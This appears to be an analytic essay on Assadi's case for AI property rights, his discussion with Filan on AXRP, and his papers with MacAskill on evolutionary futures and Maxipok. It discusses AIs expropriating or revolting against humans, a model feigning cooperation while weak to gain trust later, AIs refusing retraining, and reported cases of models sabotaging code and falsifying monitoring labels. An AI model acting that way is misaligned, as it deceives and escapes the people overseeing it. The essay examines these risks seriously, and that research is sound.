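People take what they want from animals without worrying that doing so will undermine human property law, and a very advanced AI might treat people the same way. Assadi's answer draws on Katja Grace, who argues that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if they understood the offer. Assadi adds that people might give mosquitoes fake blood in exchange for going away. Humans understand trade, so AIs could trade with them.

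Filan replied that AIs might have institutions as far beyond humans as the joint-stock company is beyond ants. Assadi compared this to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. The seller may never understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon does not take his cart. In Assadi's view, someone who understands simple property rules can keep benefiting from them while others use more complicated ones, provided both started out in the same legal system.

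The example of Amazon and the ice cream seller shows that equal sophistication isn't necessary for secure property rights. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the seller, and the people who run its courts and police have much more in common with him than AIs would have with humans. He also works for a living. In 2100, AIs might themselves run the courts and police, with no stronger party above them.

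Pigs are a harder case for Assadi, because they try to avoid death and people kill them anyway. He replied that pigs keep no rule against killing, and he thought many more people might be vegetarian if animals did. Filan pointed out that this appeal to reciprocity changes the argument. AIs were supposed to spare humans because they feared stronger AIs, not because humans had behaved well. If good behaviour is what counts, humans may be safer than pigs, but AIs' fear of being next matters less to the argument.

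Assadi also argued that AIs would have less reason to use human bodies than people have to eat pigs. Pigs are unusually good food, whereas human bodies contain only a tiny part of the matter that humans control, so an AI seeking raw materials would gain very little from them. It could still gain a great deal by taking people's land, some of which they need to live.

### What conquerors took

Some writers on AI risk, including Daniel Kokotajlo, point to technologically advanced societies that conquered weaker ones. Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything. In British India, princes still ruled about two-fifths of the territory in 1947, and the royal house of Hyderabad kept its state until independent India annexed it in 1948. Assadi could also have cited the rebellion of 1857, which dispossessed rulers and landholders joined after the British annexed Jhansi, Nagpur and Awadh.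 In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the rights of the remaining princes.

Assadi notes that in Mexico, Moctezuma's family joined the Spanish nobility and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. But Tlaxcala had fought on the Spanish side. Many ordinary people had to give Spaniards tribute and labour, and the population fell catastrophically over the following century, largely from disease.

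These conquerors had practical reasons for restraint. The British wanted taxes and allies, and Assadi himself says the Spanish kept local royalty because it made Mexico easier to run. He also recounts how the Mongols planned to turn northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. Human rentiers would have no labour to tax, and AIs would not need human nobles to govern an economy without human workers.

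The removal of the Cherokees is more troubling for Assadi's argument because they had adopted much of the American system. By the late 1820s they had commercial farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokees west, a removal in which thousands died.

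Assadi blames Indian removal on Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He thinks removal was irrational even from the Americans' point of view, because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States and made later wars more costly. He prefers Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging tribes to farm more intensively and give up the land they no longer needed.

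The contrast is less sharp than Assadi makes it. Jefferson's administration promised Georgia in 1802 that it would end Indian land claims there. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson welcomed the idea of influential Indians running up debts they would have to pay in land. Removal could also make the country poorer while enriching the Georgians who got the farms, just as a group of AIs might gain from a seizure that made AIs as a whole poorer.

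Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case of rational total expropriation. Rising seas had isolated the island for about 12,000 years, and he says its people had lost so much technology and political organisation that the British had no authorities to negotiate with. After a brief war, the survivors went into exile and, in his account, gradually died out. He told AXRP that they were exiled to "Baffin Island", but the exile was on Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast.

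Other parts of his account are open to dispute. The colonial agent George Augustus Robinson did negotiate with Aboriginal groups. In 1846, exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with the governor and kept their side of it. Aboriginal Tasmanians today also reject the claim that their people died out. Many trace their descent to women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands. Assadi acknowledges those descendants but says genetic evidence does not support many other claims to Aboriginal ancestry.

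Assadi expects humans to be safer than the Tasmanians partly because humans could negotiate. The petition weakens this distinction, because if the Tasmanians did make an agreement, their problem was that they could not enforce it. His other distinction holds up better. Humans and AIs could share a legal system for decades before the gap between them became so large. The Tasmanians and the British never shared one, though the Cherokee case shows that even a shared legal system may not be enough protection.

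### Losing part of the property

Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation, and he concedes that taking part of someone's property has sometimes made economic sense. He describes Jefferson's policy as a "semi-coerced sale" that might have left tribes with about 10 percent of their land, and considers it economically rational, though not necessarily just. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of humans and AIs, and some people to lose property in them.

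A partial loss could leave humans very well off. If they owned 10 percent of a world a hundred times as rich as today's and lost nine-tenths of their share, they would still own as much as the whole world does now. But property owners are less likely to panic over a limited seizure, so the deterrent is weaker. Limited seizures can also add up. Five rounds that each took half would leave humans with about 3 percent of what they had.

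### His estimate of the risk

Filan separated the claim that property rights would reduce the risk from advanced AI from the claim that the risk would then be low. Assadi put the chance of extinction, human slavery or something similar at roughly 5–10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He gave no calculation for the doubling. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that a single AI, or a united group of AIs, outgrows everyone else.

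The benefit of AI property rights depends heavily on whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. By Assadi's figures, property rights would reduce risk by 5–10 percentage points, almost entirely in futures without such an explosion. Someone who gave the explosion a 40 percent chance, but otherwise agreed with him, would expect a reduction of only about 3–6 points.

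## AI wages, competition and the long-term future

Assadi also argues that AI property rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. A company could then recover its training costs only from an AI that chose to hand over some of its wages, and he thinks only an aligned AI would do so.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that earns $4 billion after paying its own running costs. The company breaks even if the model pays it a quarter of those earnings. Each additional 10 percentage points brings in $400 million, so the company profits directly from making the model more willing to pay.

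Filan objected that companies would also have a strong reason to align AIs without rights, because those AIs might revolt. Assadi told AXRP that the danger of a revolt falls mostly on people outside the company. He cited Nat Turner's 1831 rebellion in Virginia, after which the state legislature debated abolishing slavery. Someone compared slavery to keeping a tiger farm, which may be profitable for the farmer but endangers the neighbours. If a company could spend $100 million to cut the world's expected losses from a revolt by $1 billion, but would bear only 1 percent of those losses, the spending would save the company only $10 million, so it probably wouldn't bother.

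Assadi is right about who bears the risk. But the Virginia legislature rejected abolition and tightened its controls on Black people instead, and a government that feared an AI revolt might also choose tighter controls. It could also make companies liable for the danger, which would give them a reason to prevent revolts. Wages reward companies only for building profitable AIs, and an AI could hand over every dollar while helping its maker cheat everyone else.

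His two arguments also conflict. An AI that gives away everything it earns has no savings to lose if property rights collapse, but if it keeps most of its wages, its maker may lose money. Assadi deals with this mainly by applying the arguments to different periods. He expects early AIs to be safe because they are aligned, and property law to provide the protection when later AIs are not aligned.

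### A hidden pause on AI

Filan had asked Salib in an earlier episode whether AI rights were secretly a proposal to pause AI, since nobody would pay to train a model that could keep its wages. Assadi remembered the question and replied that rights would cause a pause only if alignment turned out to be hard. If companies could train AIs to repay them, they would keep building AIs.

However, such a pause would come late. A company finds out whether a model will pay only after training it, so at least one uncooperative AI would already exist when investors lost interest.

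Filan suggested that people might build AIs simply to trade with them, for example to buy new cancer treatments. He doubted that this would persuade any single company, because it would bear the whole cost of training while the benefits went to everyone. Assadi compared the training cost to a signing bonus and agreed that it was too big. As he understood it, training makes up about half of a model's lifetime cost, and he had never heard of a signing bonus that made up half of someone's pay.

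Filan found Assadi's compromise, in which the company keeps a share in the AI or its wages, more convincing. He mentioned a 10 percent tax. In the example above, 10 percent would recover only $400 million of the $1 billion spent on training, so a company relying on that share would build only models it expected to earn at least ten times their training cost. A larger share would pay for more models but leave each AI with less to lose.

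Filan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if a company can train an AI to give away its wages, it can presumably train the AI to do whatever else the company wants, including not killing anyone. Rights would then add little to human safety. Assadi agreed that there would be much less point in rights if alignment were sure to work forever. He expects the first AIs to be quite easy to align, but sees no guarantee of that, and he expects later ones to drift.

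### Models beyond ten hours

Assadi thought Anthropic could easily train a version of Claude to hand over most or all of its wages. Filan suspected this was partly because Claude could not yet stay coherent for more than a couple of hours. Assadi asked whether Filan would predict that such training would become very difficult once METR's time horizon reached 10 hours. A model with that time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 10 hours.

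Filan declined to make the prediction. He expected alignment to be harder by then, but said his guess would be closer to six months. He also agreed that a model might be "playing the long game", paying up while it was weak so that people would trust it later.

Models have since passed Assadi's threshold. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 14.5 hours in February 2026, and in November it reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Models are still far short of Filan's guess of six months, which is about 1,000 hours of full-time work.

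Nobody appears to have tested whether models at this level would give up wages, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. This is some evidence that developers cannot yet count on capable models to do as they intend. But case studies don't show how often models misbehave, and a model that sabotages code in one setting might still pay its maker reliably. A test with real wages would help, but it could not rule out Filan's worry, because a model behaving well now to gain an advantage later would pass.

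### Value drift

Value drift is the gradual change in AI systems' values as successive versions are built, copied and selected. Assadi gives two reasons to expect it. First, people and AIs will make many copies of some models and few of others, so the popular models' values will spread. Second, a model's values are not stored separately from its abilities, so training it to be a better salesman may also change its values.

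Drift could happen without any mistake or plot. If 1 percent of AIs keep their wages and invest them in making copies of themselves, while the other 99 percent give theirs away, the savers may eventually outnumber the rest. Assadi wants property law to be well established before that happens.

Rights might also remove one remedy for drift. An owner who noticed that a model's goals had changed could restore an earlier version, but an AI that nobody owned could refuse. If the right to refuse work also covers retraining, a question Assadi leaves open, people would depend on property law sooner.

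### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi had already written about drift on a much larger scale in his paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023). He defines an evolutionary future as one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, does not make a future evolutionary. An evolutionary future could turn out well, because the definition concerns only whether anyone chose it.

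His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over land. Hunter-gatherers gradually moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, and most people would probably not have chosen their way of life. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

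Digital minds could go through something similar much faster, because they would be easy to copy and modify. Employers might favour versions that enjoyed work more or were more afraid of doing it badly. Over many generations, the minds could lose any trait that did not help them compete, just as whales lost their feet. Settlers in space might evolve too, until those who used resources only to reproduce and claim more territory had crowded out everyone else.

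A reasonable objection is that competition does not seem so powerful today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. These restrictions probably make the countries poorer, but rivals have not displaced them. Assadi thinks countries' freedom to keep such policies may be temporary. Growth in income per person must eventually stop if there is a limit to what people can get from fixed resources, and population growth could then push incomes back towards subsistence. Technology also changes so quickly now that competition has little time to eliminate bad practices before conditions change again, but it would have enough time if technology stagnated.

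### Three ways to stop the competition

Assadi thinks an evolutionary future would be hard to prevent without a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but lead to outcomes nobody wants. States might agree to form one, or a single country might conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and a similar jump might raise a country's share from 15 percent to 95. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth has left to support life.

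Under strong multilateral coordination, separate powers would agree to hold back and then do so. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. They moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones, and they policed the system themselves. A global agreement about AI would be harder to police, partly because of the problems with private information and commitment that affect any bargain. Even a shared inspection tool could be rigged. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote nuclear disarmament verification code that looked honest but had a hidden flaw. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

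A group with a strong defensive advantage could ignore its competitors without being overrun. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands were safe from farmers until farmers had ships that could reach the islands. Distance might protect groups in space in the same way.

Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

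He does not put numbers in. The table gives three illustrative sets.

| View | No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |
| Unsure | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Optimistic | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

These figures assume that people neither go extinct nor lose control to AIs first. A 20 percent chance of either happening would lower the "unsure" figure from 12.5 to 10 percent. The result is a lower bound because an evolutionary future could still happen under a world government that was incompetent or short-lived.

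The calculation is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three protections are missing. Assadi says only that it is hard to see how else to prevent it. If competition stayed as weak as it seems to be now, people might keep a good deal of choice for a long time without any of the three. Someone who gave this a 50 percent chance would halve the bound.

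Assadi's own proposal faces the same kind of competition. A country that let AIs keep their wages might lose business to one whose companies owned their AIs outright. He could answer that free workers often try harder, as his restaurant owner does, but a company might be able to train an AI to work hard without pay. If AI rights did put a country at a disadvantage, they would need one of the same three protections to survive.

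Even secure property would not give people much say over the future if they spent all their income. Suppose people start with 10 percent of the world's wealth and the amount they own stays constant, while AIs reinvest enough for their wealth to grow by 5 percent a year. After 50 years, the human share would be about 1 percent.

### Maxipok and the world government

Assadi noted in 2023 that a totalitarian world government might be unusually stable, since it would have no rivals to fall behind. He did not conclude that people should build a world government. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and MacAskill ask how to weigh a danger like lasting totalitarianism against the danger of extinction.

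MacAskill and Assadi criticise Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They accept that such catastrophes matter enormously, but argue that people could also make the long-term future better or worse by smaller amounts.

They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript b stands for a baseline in which nobody acts, and x for the action. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the gain from acting is

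(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

In the main example, terrorists may soon have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of civilisation by 5 percent at all future times.

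| | Chance of survival | Value if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the world government makes things worse by 0.04. Maxipok recommends it anyway.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the 5 percent loss being permanent. If the loss applied to only a tenth of the future's value, the world government would score 0.995 and be the better choice. The example also leaves out the benefit that interested Assadi in 2023. If competition without a world government would reduce the future's value by 10 percent, the value in the first row would fall to about 0.89, and the world government would again be the better choice.

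### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would be a good rule if almost every likely future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, whatever anyone did. MacAskill and Assadi call this condition Dichotomy. Avoiding catastrophe would then be nearly all that mattered, because there would be few futures in between to aim for.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent society would keep improving until it was close to ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

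Another argument is that value has an upper limit and a pleasant future would be near it. A hundred billion happy, free people might be about as good as things can get. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. If so, futures could range from good to extremely bad, and survival might be bad on average.

The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than an ordinary good one, which would make an ordinary good future nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness or loudness rises much more slowly than the intensity of the light or sound, which suggests that feelings may not have such extreme peaks.

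They think Dichotomy fails even if the best uses are that much better, because different groups may divide the future's resources. If people who use resources in the best way control 30 percent of space, the future gets roughly 30 percent of its possible value. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, making the total hard to change. This would be true if the groups formed their values independently, but a popular ideology or a widely used AI model could influence many of them at once.

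Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the strongest reply in the Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi's summary of the paper. He starts from the fact that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can give the wrong answer in some cases and still be the best one available. Showing that better actions sometimes exist is not enough to replace it, because people also need a practical way to find them.

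Cotton-Barratt also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which perhaps most of the ways people could permanently lock in a worse future would leave it with less than 10 percent of the value it might have had. Those outcomes would count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to avoid them. He allowed for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

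Given this, Maxipok still fails in the world-government example, but it is less clear how much the failure matters. MacAskill and Assadi do not estimate how often people face choices like the one in that example, which would be hard to do.

### Locking in the rights of digital beings

Small improvements matter in the very long run only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi define lock-in as civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, and they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. One route is an AI that enforces a constitution. It could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the originals. Another route is settling space, where star systems may be so easy to defend that the first owners keep them indefinitely.

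The first route seems to conflict with Assadi's prediction that AI values will drift. The two are compatible if values drift when many AIs compete and nobody is in charge, but get locked in when someone has enough power to stop the competition. In 2023 he already thought that advanced AI could make either outcome more likely. Defence protects groups from competition in the 2023 paper, and in the 2026 paper it is also a way for bad values to last forever.

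MacAskill and Assadi list the legal rights of digital beings among what people could lock in. They do not discuss AI property rights specifically, but a law that let AIs own land and shares would be an early decision about those legal rights. Once AIs held most of the world's wealth, people could hardly revoke their property rights without the sort of seizure that Assadi wants everyone to fear.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major laws and treaties, particularly on digital rights and space, should lapse unless governments renew them, so that mistakes don't become permanent. This would be a problem for AI property rights, because an AI whose savings depended on a vote every twenty years would have less to lose from a revolt and might have good reason to start one before the vote.
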